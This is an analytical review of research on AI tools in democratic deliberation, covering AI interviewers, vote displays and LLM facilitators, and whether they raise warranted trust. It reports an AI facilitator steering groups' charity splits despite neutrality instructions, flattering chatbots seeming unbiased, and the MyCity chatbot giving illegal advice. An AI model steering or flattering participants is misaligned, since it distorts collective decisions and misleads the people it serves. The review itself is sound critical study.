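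Lazar and Manuali are more concerned with uses beyond summarising. They sort the uses of LLMs in democracy into four roles: summarising what people say, aggregating it into a collective view, representing individuals by predicting their judgements, and facilitating discussion. The boundaries between these roles are thin. They write that, at the limit, summarisation is itself a decision procedure because it converts many different inputs into a single output. In one project they describe, researchers used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train LLMs to predict individuals' political preferences, with the aim of having the models stand in for those people in a collective decision.

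Lazar and Manuali object to this approach on two grounds. First, they argue that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, and that automating those parts destroys this value even if the results stay the same. Second, they argue that people with unequal power and deep disagreements need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile their interests. Mill Street shows the force of the second objection, because the shopkeeper and the cyclists can't all have what they want. If the shopkeeper loses a vote by 600 to 400, she can ask for a recount, but if she loses because of a model's prediction of what her neighbours would prefer, there are no votes to recount and she has to take the organisers' word that she lost fairly.

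The critics also care whether participants have to answer one another. An AI interviewer may record a resident's objection perfectly without anyone who favours the closure having to reply to her. AI simulations go further by replacing the resident herself. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a 2025 essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes a critique by Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels of simulations that stand in for genuine participation.

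The political scientist David Altman belongs only partly to this camp. His *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) is about referendums that citizens initiate, and it opens with an invented campaign in 2029. AI finds a popular grievance, drafts a proposal for mass deportations, organises the collection of signatures within days and fills online forums with fake citizens. The proposal wins 58% of the vote. The formal steps are in order, since citizens started the process and voted, but there has been very little deliberation. Altman criticises automated persuasion and mobilisation. He prefers a future of "Augmented Deliberation", with safeguards such as independent audits of algorithms, which Enríquez and colleagues could probably support.

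Much of the critics' case about legitimacy is about what makes a decision deserve acceptance, which no survey of participants can settle. If everyone endorsed the healthcare summary that buried the Spanish speakers' concern, the critics would have more reason to worry, because the trust would be unwarranted. The critics also make narrower causal claims that are easier to check. They claim that AI summaries lose minority concerns, that the people who raised those concerns can't detect the loss, and that acceptance falls when they find out.

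### Follow-through

Gordon has spent nearly two decades helping local governments bring people to public meetings, using games, art and theatre. Gordon is proud of the work but reports that governments seldom want to use the views they collect. Officials gain political power from holding a meeting but very little from analysing the notes. They also fear that if they really listen, residents will hold them accountable for more than they can deliver.

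If Gordon is right, there are four links to check:

1. Governments already collect more comments than they use.
2. They lack the will, the staff or the authority to use them, and AI does not supply these.
3. AI makes it cheaper to collect comments, so unanswered ones pile up faster.
4. People judge a government by whether it acts on what they said and explains itself, so trust rises where it does and stays flat or falls where it doesn't.

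The last two links together imply that better listening tools could reduce trust. Noveck warns that engagement without action becomes "performative listening" and breeds cynicism. Suppose a council used to run 5 consultations a year and act on 3. With AI, it runs 50 and acts on 6. It now acts on twice as many consultations, but it ignores 44 instead of 2. Whether trust rises or falls depends on whether residents notice the 6 or the 44, and nobody can work that out by reasoning alone.

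Gordon and Weinberg disagree somewhat about the second link, with Gordon mostly describing unwillingness and Weinberg mostly describing incapacity. Weinberg says public bodies have too few people who understand AI, write vague specifications that vendors interpret as they like, and routinely waive their right to audit the software. Weinberg thinks the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist and that the most urgent spending should be on staff, standards, open-source platforms and coordination. That spending should help if the problem is incapacity, but if the mayor doesn't want to know what the public thinks, she will ignore even excellent reports from a well-staffed consultation office.

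AI might have some effect even on an unwilling mayor. *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) accepts that AI can't create democratic commitment where none exists, but suggests that it could make it harder for officials to ignore citizens by helping citizens coordinate. A council can dismiss 300 scattered complaints about Mill Street more easily than a public map showing that cyclists and shopkeepers support the same compromise. The essay presents this as a possibility, which seems about right.

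Gordon's best example of follow-through involved no AI. In 2022, Evanston, Illinois, received health data that, by Gordon's account, showed life expectancy in its mostly Black Fifth Ward was 16 years below the city average. Before releasing the data, the city invited people in the neighbourhood to review it, question it and add what they knew. Gordon says residents were then generally willing to work with the city on the problem and did not treat the figures with suspicion. This is a plausible account of how trust forms, but it is one case with no comparison neighbourhood, and Gordon reports residents' willingness to cooperate rather than a measured change in trust.

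The counterexample is New York's MyCity chatbot, which the city launched in 2023 to answer questions about business, housing and workers' rights. It reportedly told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and employers they could take a cut of workers' tips. Both are illegal there, and the chatbot has since gone offline. Such advice won't help a city's reputation, but MyCity gave out information and didn't collect opinions, so it is weak evidence about whether a good deliberation tool would affect trust.

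### Where the views fit together

These positions overlap more than they seem to. Enríquez and colleagues explicitly adopt Lazar and Manuali's rule that LLMs should be kept away from formal democratic decisions, while helping in the "informal public sphere", where citizens inform themselves, organise and hold leaders to account. Both teams would presumably let an LLM explain the traffic study to residents but not decide whether to close the street.

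Some uses of the tools are hard to class as either part of the informal conversation or part of the decision. For example, a council might commission an AI summary of residents' comments and vote the next morning. Enríquez and colleagues count summarising as support for deliberation. Lazar and Manuali remark that a summary can itself be a decision procedure, which suggests that they would be warier, at least where councillors read nothing else. So the two sides can endorse the same rule and still disagree about the most common use of the tools.

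There is also wide agreement that participants should be able to see and correct what the software does with their views. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the model's predictions about them so they can correct mistakes immediately. Weinberg wants organisers to return each summary to the participants for correction before it reaches the decision-makers. Noveck says AI-assisted listening should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, let readers trace claims back to the evidence, let the people it represents contest it, and connect to decisions that matter. Tang told the Canadian senators that people should have a right to know when AI affects a decision about them and to challenge the outcome. These measures, if they worked, would answer much of the complaint about opaque summaries. They would do less to answer the complaint about mutual justification, because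 people can correct the record of their own views without hearing from anyone who disagrees with them.

Tang's evidence also supports the case for follow-through about as well as the case for wider listening. In Taiwan, a petition with 5,000 signatures could force ministers to deliberate on its subject, and the proposals on scam ads quickly became law. Officials both listened and acted, so the Taiwanese record alone can't show which of the two mattered for trust. Some uses of AI might serve both. Weinberg suggests using it to compare what citizens recommended with what the government later did and publishing the results, which would make follow-through easier to see and harder to fake.

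### Five questions on which they part

The remaining disagreements are about facts. Few of these writers make predictions as specific as those below, so most entries are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | Wider listening | Lost legitimacy | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do losers accept decisions more readily? | Yes, because they had a fair hearing | No, and less readily once they learn how AI handled their views | Mainly if the council explains why it decided against them |
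| Does a process that feels fair tend to be fair? | Usually, if the designers follow sound principles | Often not, because a fluent summary hides what it left out | Early impressions mean little until the council responds |
| Does the presence of AI put people off? | Not much, if it only assists | Yes, and more so the closer it gets to the decision | It depends on whether they trust the body using it |
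| Does trust spread to institutions and non-participants? | Yes, as more people take part | No, or only in an unwarranted form | Only where people can see that the institution acted |
| Do people feel more connected? | Yes, if they actually talk to each other | No, if software takes the place of contact | It depends on the relationships around the tool |

The views in the first and last columns differ on what has to change for losers to accept a decision. Suppose the council gives the same explanation to two groups of people who opposed closing Mill Street, one that went through an AI-supported discussion and one that went through an ordinary consultation. Supporters of wider listening should still expect a gap in acceptance between the two groups. Gordon should expect a small gap at most, and a larger one between residents who got an explanation and residents who got none.

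The critics' most important question is about fairness, because its answer determines how to read the answers to the others. If losers accept a decision after a process that quietly dropped their arguments, a trial that measured only acceptance would record a success. Enríquez and colleagues have reason to worry about this too. They cite experiments in which people saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although the two were equally biased in opposite directions, so a facilitator that flattered everybody might score very well on perceived fairness.

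Even enthusiasts see a risk in how people react to AI. Tessler and colleagues mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a result because an algorithm produced it, even if the result is better than a person's. Gordon cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and describes a crisis of trust in AI alongside the one in government. A council that adopts these tools might combine two things residents already distrust. But if distrust of AI is mostly distrust of whoever is using it, a well-liked council could announce its AI facilitator without losing trust.

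If 5,000 people in a town of 50,000 take part and their trust in the council rises by 10 percentage points, trust across the whole town rises by 1 point unless the effect spreads to people who did not take part. Supporters of wider listening can try to get far more people to take part, or count on participants to influence their friends and families. Those who emphasise follow-through would look for gains in trust from visible changes on the street, since a resident who never heard of the consultation can still see that lorries may now unload until nine.

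Those who hope the tools will widen listening disagree about the role of personal connection. Roy and colleagues describe a town whose residents trade insults online over a zoning law and begin to build trust only when they meet face to face. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who exchange texts only with a mediator miss much of the trust and empathy that grow in a shared conversation, although they may speak more honestly. They leave open whether a good agreement needs such bonds to last. The bonds are close to the main point for Tang, who wants societies under attack from disinformation to shift from "vertical" trust in institutions to "horizontal" trust among everyday people. A tool could build horizontal trust without changing residents' opinion of the council.

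## Whether people accept decisions that go against them

Losers of real votes are hard to compare across different kinds of process because nobody knows beforehand who will lose. To avoid this problem, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, asked 181 people to vote on three proposals and told each person after every vote that the group had decided the other way.

### An experiment in which everyone lost

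The researchers recruited liberals, moderates and conservatives through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. All participants lived in the United States and had at least a year's work experience. The proposals were to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, to use race and gender in hiring decisions to combat inequality, and to strongly prioritise domestic job applicants over foreign ones.

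The experiment varied two things, one of which was whether people had an interview before voting. Ninety people spent about 45 minutes talking aloud to an AI interviewer about their childhood, their work and their experience of the three topics, then came back to vote about a week later. The other 91 voted without an interview.

The study also varied whether participants saw the interviewees' predicted views. After voting on a proposal, 86 of the 181 participants saw a chart with an avatar for each interviewee. An LLM had used the interviews to predict each person's support for the proposal, from 0 to 100, and the chart placed the avatars by that score. These participants had to open three profiles, one each with low, middle and high predicted support. In each, they could hear the interviewee describe, for example, a job or an experience of discrimination, and then guess how that person would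 vote.

Everyone finished on a page that gave the result and a brief explanation. The voices were real, but Fulay and colleagues chose which profiles to show so that the display would match the fixed result. People who voted for the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd whose predicted support averaged 41, and people who voted against it saw one that averaged 63.

The two variations make four groups: 42 people had both the interview and the display, 48 had only the interview, 44 had only the display, and 47 had neither.

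### What the display changed

Fulay and colleagues report effects in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how widely answers vary, to compare questions with different scales. Among people who had not done the interview, the display raised trust in the outcomes by 0.71 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the display trusted the outcomes more than about 76% of those who did not. Understanding of how the decisions came about rose by 0.77 SD, and both effects are large for a few minutes spent on a website.

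Participants did not change their minds about the policies, although they reported feeling that their views had moved a little. The estimated shift in support was 0.10 SD, with a 90% interval from −0.07 to 0.28. The display therefore raised trust without converting people to the winning side. This matters for losers' consent because people found the vote more believable even though they still disagreed with the result.

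The evidence that they would go along with the result is weaker. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34 SD, with p = .06, meaning that chance would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time if the display had no effect. Answers to all five questions behind that score rose, but by different amounts. Agreement with "I would be willing to abide by the specific proposal decisions" rose by nearly 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. Agreement that one would still adhere to decisions "even if I disagreed" rose by only 0.14 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. It is also hard to know what compliance would mean here, because a crowd-worker who opposes a $30 minimum wage has little to obey or disobey. The shopkeeper on Mill Street, by contrast, can defy a decision by parking a lorry across the barrier.

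The researchers also talked to 22 participants who had volunteered, and their comments help explain the numbers. People with the display liked seeing where others stood, and one remarked that normally you learn only the outcome. People without it described a "black box" and suspected rigging. One person who had done the interview but seen no display said that if a proposal passed, the organisers must have listened, and if it failed, they hadn't. This fits the argument by Esaiasson and colleagues that people judge a process largely by whether they got what they wanted.

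A participant who had both the interview and the display suspected that the vote percentages were invented, then came across a recording of their own voice and decided that the profiles were genuine. They were, but Fulay and colleagues had fixed the result because their design required it. Agreement with "I trust the legitimacy of the votes" was still about 1.5 points higher with the display. A display of authentic voices can therefore make people trust a result that doesn't deserve it, so a council that used one would also have to give residents some way to check the count.

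### Respect for opponents, but no wish to meet them

The display also changed how people saw those who disagreed with them. It raised respect for the other participants and the sense that their views were rational, each by 0.58 SD. People felt they had more in common with the others (0.40 SD) and felt more connected to them (0.82 SD).

Some of these comparisons exaggerate the display's benefit. People were asked how connected they felt to the participants whose interviews had informed the proposals, but those without the display had never seen or heard any of these participants. One person wondered whether they existed. The largest effect in the experiment, 1.42 SD on learning about others, does little more than confirm that the display showed people information about others.

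A set of questions about political opponents in general avoids this problem, because people can answer it without having met anyone. Respect for people with different views rose by 0.29 SD after adjustment for each person's initial answers, a smaller but more convincing effect.

Neither curiosity about the other participants nor willingness to interact with them increased, and both estimates were slightly below zero. In the follow-up interviews, some people wanted to continue the conversation, but one feared that it would not end well for either side. Hearing an opponent's life story seems to have humanized the opponent without making an argument with them more appealing.

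Some participants were also unpersuaded by personal stories. Fulay and colleagues had instructed the LLM to prefer personal experiences to statements of opinion, because earlier research suggests that experiences bridge political divides better than facts do. One participant dismissed "sob stories" as a basis for broad policy and wanted people to answer the other side's arguments. Another was more impressed by a nurse who described staff shortages than by people who said a higher wage would help them personally. An organiser who shows only moving testimony may therefore leave out the reasons that some people on the losing side want to hear.

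### Why the interview did not add to trust

Among people who did not see the display, the interview raised agreement with "I felt heard during this process" by about two points out of seven. But they were only slightly more likely to say that their input had been valuable, and their trust in the outcomes rose by just 0.19 SD, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.50. Fulay and colleagues combine three questions into a "felt heard" score, which rose by 0.51 SD, but the answers to the three agree poorly with one another, so they are more informative separately.

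This result is some evidence against the idea that people accept decisions once they feel heard. Lind and Tyler's account would predict that a 45-minute hearing increases acceptance. However, the interval is wide, so there could still be a modest effect. The interviewer was also a program with no authority, and people may not take being heard by it as a sign that they count as members of a group.

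The display and the interview together did less for trust than the display alone. The table gives each group's difference, in SDs, from people who had neither, calculated from Fulay and colleagues' regression results.

| | Interview only | Display only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in outcomes | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Understanding of decisions | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
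| Feeling heard | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Feeling connected | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The headline figure, a 0.71 SD increase in trust from the display, applies only to people who had not given an interview. Among those who had, the increase was 0.53 SD smaller (the interaction), or 0.18 SD. A rough 90% interval for that 0.18 is about −0.1 to 0.5, so the display may have done nothing for these people or may have helped them moderately. Averaged over everyone, the display raised trust by about 0.45 SD.

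Fulay and colleagues guess that interviewees felt more invested in the process and so reacted more strongly when decisions went against them. This is plausible, since a shopkeeper who has spent 45 minutes explaining her loading bay may resent losing more than a neighbour who only ticked a box. If the guess is right, most of these tools may make losing harder to accept, because they ask people to contribute first and then show them what everyone contributed. The 42 people who had both are the closest match to that sequence.

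Another possible explanation is that the interviewees were different to begin with. The researchers invited them back for the vote but recruited new people for the two groups without interviews, so only the interviewees had chosen to return for a second session. The analysis adjusts for age, income, politics and several other characteristics, but not for how much people expected from the process. This problem does not affect the comparisons between people who saw the display and people who did not, because those were made separately among interviewees and among new recruits.

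Interviewees also saw the LLM's guess about their own position, which nobody else saw. Across the three proposals, these guesses put people on the wrong side about 18% of the time. People could object to their placement, but those who were misplaced had less reason to trust the rest of the chart.

The interaction could also be due to chance. With 18 outcomes, about one interaction would reach p < .05 even if none were real, and two did, for trust and for learning about the topics. But 14 of the 18 interactions are negative, which makes chance somewhat less likely, even though the outcomes overlap and so aren't independent evidence. The result justifies repeating the experiment, but it is too weak to support advising councils not to interview people.

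### How much of the effect comes from AI

The display's effect on trust is large enough to distinguish from zero despite the small groups. Even a stricter 95% interval would run from roughly 0.35 to 1.07 SD. A 95% interval for the effect on willingness to comply would just include zero.

The larger problem is the comparison group, which had neither the interview nor the display. Its members voted, learned that they had lost and read that the majority had decided. Fulay and colleagues concede that this may have been an artificially weak comparison for social cohesion, and the same seems true for trust. One participant in the group complained of having nothing to go on and said that a percentage would have made the result more believable. A simple bar chart of the votes might therefore have produced part of the 0.71 effect.

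The display combined a picture of where everyone stood with the interviewees' backgrounds, experiences and voices, and the researchers say they could not separate the effects of these features. None of them requires AI, since a council clerk could publish a tally and half a dozen recorded statements. The AI made the material quick to gather, with more than 90 interviews in two days, and it chose the excerpts. The experiment therefore supports the claim that openness about other people's views makes a lost vote more credible. But no group saw a display that a person had assembled by hand, so the experiment can't show whether an AI-built one works better.

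Several participants asked for things that neither the interview nor the display provided. One objected that "the majority supported it" is not a reason. Another wanted a sentence or two explaining why a proposal had failed, and others wanted to revise the proposals or vote again. These requests fit Gordon's view that people judge a process by what the institution does with it. The experiment can't test that view, because no institution was involved and nothing happened after the vote.

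Every participant lost, so the results also do not show how the display affects winners' trust. If it raises trust equally among winners and losers, the gap in trust between them does not change.

### A comparison with ordinary deliberation

A trial at the University of Turku in Finland includes the comparison that Fulay and colleagues' study lacks. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes another 2×2 design, in which all the students deliberate. Some groups have AI help while they learn about the topic, some while they combine their viewpoints, some during both and some during neither. The outcomes include knowledge, attitudes, trust and judgements of how good the deliberation was. If trust differs between the groups, the researchers can attribute the difference to the AI, since only its use varies.

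*Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026) describes discussions in April 2026 in which 470 students considered how the university should regulate AI in its courses. They met on Zoom in 86 small groups for about two hours each, with trained human facilitators. The students questioned experts and an AI agent, and each group then wrote three recommendations.

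Kulha and colleagues report averages for all the students together and leave the effects of the language model for a later publication. On a scale from 0 to 10, students gave 8.4 to the fairness of the drafting, 9.0 to their opportunities to express an opinion and 9.5 to how respectfully the others treated them. They gave 7.8 to the statement that the results would influence the university. These scores are excellent, but they don't show whether the AI helped, made no difference or did slight harm.

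They also come from a setting where few people faced a decision they opposed. Groups aimed for recommendations that everyone could support and voted only as a last resort. The university's management had little to object to either. According to the University of Turku's *Clear guidelines and training on the use of AI*, the vice rector who received the recommendations was delighted that they were "very much in line" with what the university was already doing. Even when the comparison between groups is published, it will probably show more about trust among people who largely agreed than about whether people accept decisions that go against them.

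### More accepting losers, or fewer of them

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Berkeley have run several experiments on deliberation.io, an open-source platform that lets organisers combine surveys, comment voting and AI conversations. The experiment most relevant to perceived legitimacy, a pilot described in *DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025), does not need an LLM. It varied only the order in which people read others' comments. One group started with comments close to their own view and ended with very different ones, a second group read them in the reverse order, and a third in random order.

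People who saw comments similar to their own views first felt more strongly that the process was legitimate and respectful, and that it represented them, than people who saw comments in random order. Perhaps readers who see their own opinion first relax enough to read the rest. The researchers also asked whether people would support a decision that came out of the process, but their written results cover only legitimacy, representation and respect. No decision followed, so nobody in the pilot had lost. The finding is still useful to organisers, because every platform has to show comments in some order. It also shows that perceived legitimacy can easily change without any change in the fairness of the decision.

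Another module, Face of the Crowd, shows people how opinions are distributed. In an experiment about using the military against peaceful protest, Pei and colleagues found that seeing the distribution increased cross-party agreement that protest deserves protection, and made people more willing to sign a petition or contact a representative. The module resembles the chart in Fulay and colleagues' display, but Pei and colleagues used it to reveal existing agreement. On Mill Street, where 400 people oppose the closure, an accurate picture would reveal disagreement.

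Two further lines of work deal more with what people want than with how they react to losing. In the first, an LLM asks participants open-ended questions about their own arguments without offering opinions. Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, registered a plan to test this with 1,500 people debating whether those with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. The comparison groups wrote a paragraph of reflection, talked to an LLM about their emotions, had an LLM correct their grammar, or waited for two minutes. The grammar group separates the effect of being questioned from the effect of dealing with an AI. *Beyond argumentation* reports that the questioning moderated extreme positions on the issue more than reflective writing or the other two uses of an LLM did. However, the registered main outcomes were thoughtfulness and compromise,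 and the plan lists no measure of trust or legitimacy.

In the second, which the researchers call Dynamic Deliberation, an AI writes possible consensus statements between rounds of discussion, lets participants vote on them, and suggests a focus for the next round. *Beyond Moderation* reports that participants preferred these conversations and their outcomes, and that the effects were strongest among people who began with the most extreme views. MIT GOV/LAB, a research group, helped develop the platform and piloted it with the government of Washington, DC. Based on preliminary results, the group says AI-moderated conversation "may help" the legitimacy of the process.

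People with extreme views are the most likely to lose a vote, so it is encouraging that they liked the outcomes best. But liking an outcome is different from accepting one you dislike. If an AI facilitator finds a version of the Mill Street plan that lets lorries in until nine, the shopkeeper may support it, so she would no longer be on the losing side. That would be an achievement, possibly a more valuable one than getting her to accept a plan she still opposes. Higher average acceptance could reflect either result, so researchers would need to record who still opposed the final decision and whether they accepted it.

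### A street redesign with almost no opponents

*Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a subject very close to the Mill Street case. The researchers asked 200 people, mostly in the United Kingdom, to imagine living in a fictional city and to vote on a street plan. The plan, adapted from a real project in Lausanne, Switzerland, would remove parking spaces and add bike lanes, benches and trees. Half learned about it from text and pictures, and half from a narrated 360-degree video. Everyone could then talk to two LLM guides, one that answered factual questions and one that encouraged reflection.

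The experiment measured trust in the guides, and 53% of participants had very or extremely high trust in the information the guides gave. It did not measure whether participants considered the vote legitimate. It also did not compare people who had guides with people who had none, because it randomized only the format of the information.

The study could not have measured losers' consent anyway, because 97% of one group and 95% of the other approved the plan, leaving about eight opponents out of 200. Hausladen and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test needs a more divisive project. They also mention that newspaper comments on the real Lausanne scheme were almost entirely negative. The commenters may be no more typical than the volunteers, but the volunteers were giving up parking spaces in an imaginary city, so they lost nothing themselves.

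Four participants were hostile to the plan throughout their conversations, and one described it as a step towards caging people in prisons. The guide meant to encourage reflection could not get any of them to consider another point of view. Some other participants thought the guides were promoting the project. Someone who opposed the decision and gets that impression has a new reason to reject the result, but the experiment had too few opponents to show how often this would happen.

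## Whether a process that feels fair is fair

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, rejects the goal of many supporters of these tools. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she says, citing the people who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She wants people to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, she says that polls have "absolutely no point" as a way of finding out whether it is wise to trust someone in complex matters.

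Questionnaires that ask participants whether a discussion was fair have the same limitation. A council might even benefit from this limitation. O'Neill remarks in the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* that misplaced trust does nothing for the people who place it but can be quite valuable to those who dupe others. To learn whether trust in AI-supported deliberation is warranted, researchers need evidence of who spoke, whose points were kept, and whether the software changed the result.

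### Popular facilitators, unchanged inequality

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of evidence from two experiments at Google DeepMind. The 879 participants worked in groups of three to divide a real $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately proposed a split among three of the charities, discussed it by text for up to five minutes, then privately proposed a final split. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on the payout, so members had a reason to agree.

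The first experiment (204 people) compared three LLMs as facilitators. The second (675 people) is more useful here because every group also had a round without a facilitator. In another round, an LLM summarised the discussion, and in a third, it checked for problems on a list, such as a silent member or agreement without reasons. The order of the rounds was random.

| | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
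|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement (0–100 scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement or made members' contributions more equal. Yet when participants looked back on all three rounds, they preferred having a facilitator, and many praised it for including everyone. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". They say people preferred the LLMs mainly for their inclusivity, but inclusivity comes first only in the combined comments about both facilitators. People who preferred the summarising facilitator mentioned its recaps more often than its inclusivity (141 comments against 90), and people who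 preferred the problem-spotting one mentioned its questions more often than its inclusivity (134 against 106).

There was also little inequality for a facilitator to remove. Without one, members sent an average of five messages each, typically varying by about one and a half messages (a variance of 2.22). Message counts could miss a facilitator's contribution if it got the others to take a quiet member's one remark seriously. That should have raised "felt heard" scores, although at 4.5 out of 5 they had little room to rise.

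The paper's most alarming claim is that participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which facilitators influenced the outcome. But the survey had no question about trust. Its questions covered satisfaction, feeling heard, how well the group worked together, comfort with the LLM and whether the LLM made the discussion more productive. The claim therefore seems to be an inference from people's preferences and comments, and someone can like having a note-taker without trusting the process. The data support a narrower conclusion, that people preferred a process that may have steered them.

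### How a neutral summary can move money

The evidence of steering comes from how groups divided the money. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of a round's budget with the problem-spotting facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Both facilitators were instructed to be neutral and not to introduce ideas of their own.

Parisi and colleagues think repetition was the cause. The facilitators often restated splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones. Once a number appears in a summary, it can become an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. It also starts to look like a serious option, even if only one person mentioned it in passing.

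In one conversation from the first experiment, three people were dividing money between two animal charities and a housing charity for orphans. One had given the orphans 20%, and another had given them nothing but offered to change. The facilitator's next summary included the 50/50/0 split, which left nothing for the orphans, and within seconds the first person offered to move to it. The facilitator then proposed that split and asked each member in turn to confirm it, so the orphans got nothing. It did ask twice whether anyone wanted to keep some money for them.

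These three might have ended up there anyway. In a round without a facilitator, another group adopted one member's 50/30/20 split in about a minute, so people also anchor on each other's proposals. But a facilitator has no visible stake and may talk far more than anyone else. In the first experiment, Google's Gemini averaged 539 words per round, while the three members together averaged 116. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which had the same loose instructions, opened one discussion by proposing three splits, and a participant replied "option b".

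The steering result is less certain than the finding about speaking. Parisi and colleagues did not design the experiment to test it, and they call the analysis exploratory. Each charity came up in only about 75 discussions per condition. The comparison also used final splits without subtracting the initial ones, so the groups that discussed the women's fund with a facilitator may have liked it less from the start. The p-value (below .001) makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the test overstated the certainty if it treated three people who had just agreed on a split as independent observations.

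If every round had counted equally, the two shifts would have cost the women's fund only about $65 of the $6,281 in the second experiment. But a shift of 5.5 percentage points in how a town divides $10 million would move $550,000. The participants who cared most about the outcome were the least likely to prefer the round without a facilitator, so the people with the most to lose from steering may welcome the software most.

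The null result on agreement is limited because the median group finished at 100 on the 100-point scale even without a facilitator, which left facilitators little room to improve it. Participants also had five minutes for discussion, had no personal interest in any of the charities, and were rewarded for agreeing. A facilitator might have a larger effect, good or bad, in a longer discussion among people who really disagree.

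### A task with a right answer

Córdova and colleagues found a clear benefit from the facilitator that could summarise, nudge quiet members and play devil's advocate. They asked 138 groups to pick the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each candidate had ten attributes. The whole group could see four, and each member privately saw two more. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own information pointed to one of the other two, so members had to pool what they knew to identify the best one.

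Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly. The figure was 26 of 46 (56.5%) with an LLM facilitator that addressed the whole group, and the same when each member had a private facilitator. The LLM had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it could not have hinted at the answer.

Some of this gain may have come from greater unanimity. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members picked the right candidate, so a group with two correct members counted as wrong until the third joined them. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously for any candidate (the odds were more than four times as high). Members with private facilitators revealed barely more of the six private facts about the best candidate than unaided members did (1.9 against 1.7), which suggests that pooling information doesn't fully explain the gain. Members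 with a shared facilitator revealed 2.3.

In the hiring task, everyone wants the same thing and people disagree only because they know different facts. A facilitator that reveals a fact helps the whole group, and researchers can check the group's choice against the correct answer. The charity groups all had the same descriptions but disagreed about which causes matter more, such as oceans or orphans. Their task has no correct split, so if a facilitator's summaries change the result, nobody can say that they improved it.

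The Mill Street decision involves both kinds of disagreement. Only the shopkeeper knows that lorries unload at her back door before nine, and a well-timed nudge could get her to say so. How much her income should count against children's safety is a question of values, and a facilitator that kept repeating one resident's answer could sway the group. However, the two experiments also used different LLMs, instructions and discussion times, which could help explain the contrast between them.

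### What the Habermas Machine achieved

The best-known results on AI mediation are older. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in the UK. They built it on Chinchilla, a dated LLM that is small by current standards.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest advantage over amateur mediators. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but members endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length.

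Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less like one person's opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the group fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, perhaps because its statements seemed less personal.

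The machine also left groups less divided. The researchers subtracted the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group that split four to one scored 80 − 20 = 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one of the three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, scores did not change. However, in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation in general and not from AI.

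If many groups shift towards the same view, the machine may be steering them. In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people discussed the same nine questions in small groups. On five of the questions, opinion tended to shift in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no significant relationship between the direction in which the machine's statements leaned and the direction in which groups moved. But the estimate was positive, and no group discussed these questions without the machine. The shifts could have come from good arguments that many groups thought of independently, or from the machine slightly influencing every group in the same direction.

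The assembly resembled the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. This makes a panel look fair but does not guarantee a fair mix of opinions. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) simulated panels drawn from 1,151 survey respondents. Panels with the right demographic mix, and even the right mix of party supporters, matched the respondents' concern about climate change no better than panels drawn purely at random. The respondents cared more about whether a panel member shared their politics than about age or gender.

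### Objectivity in the eye of the participant

In May 2025, *Science*, which had published the experiments, ran a letter about them by the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they worry that participants saw the machine as objective. People's trust in it may come from misunderstanding the choices its designers made, such as how to combine rankings and how to tune the models. Cohen and Kugelberg call for research into how such perceptions affect what groups decide.

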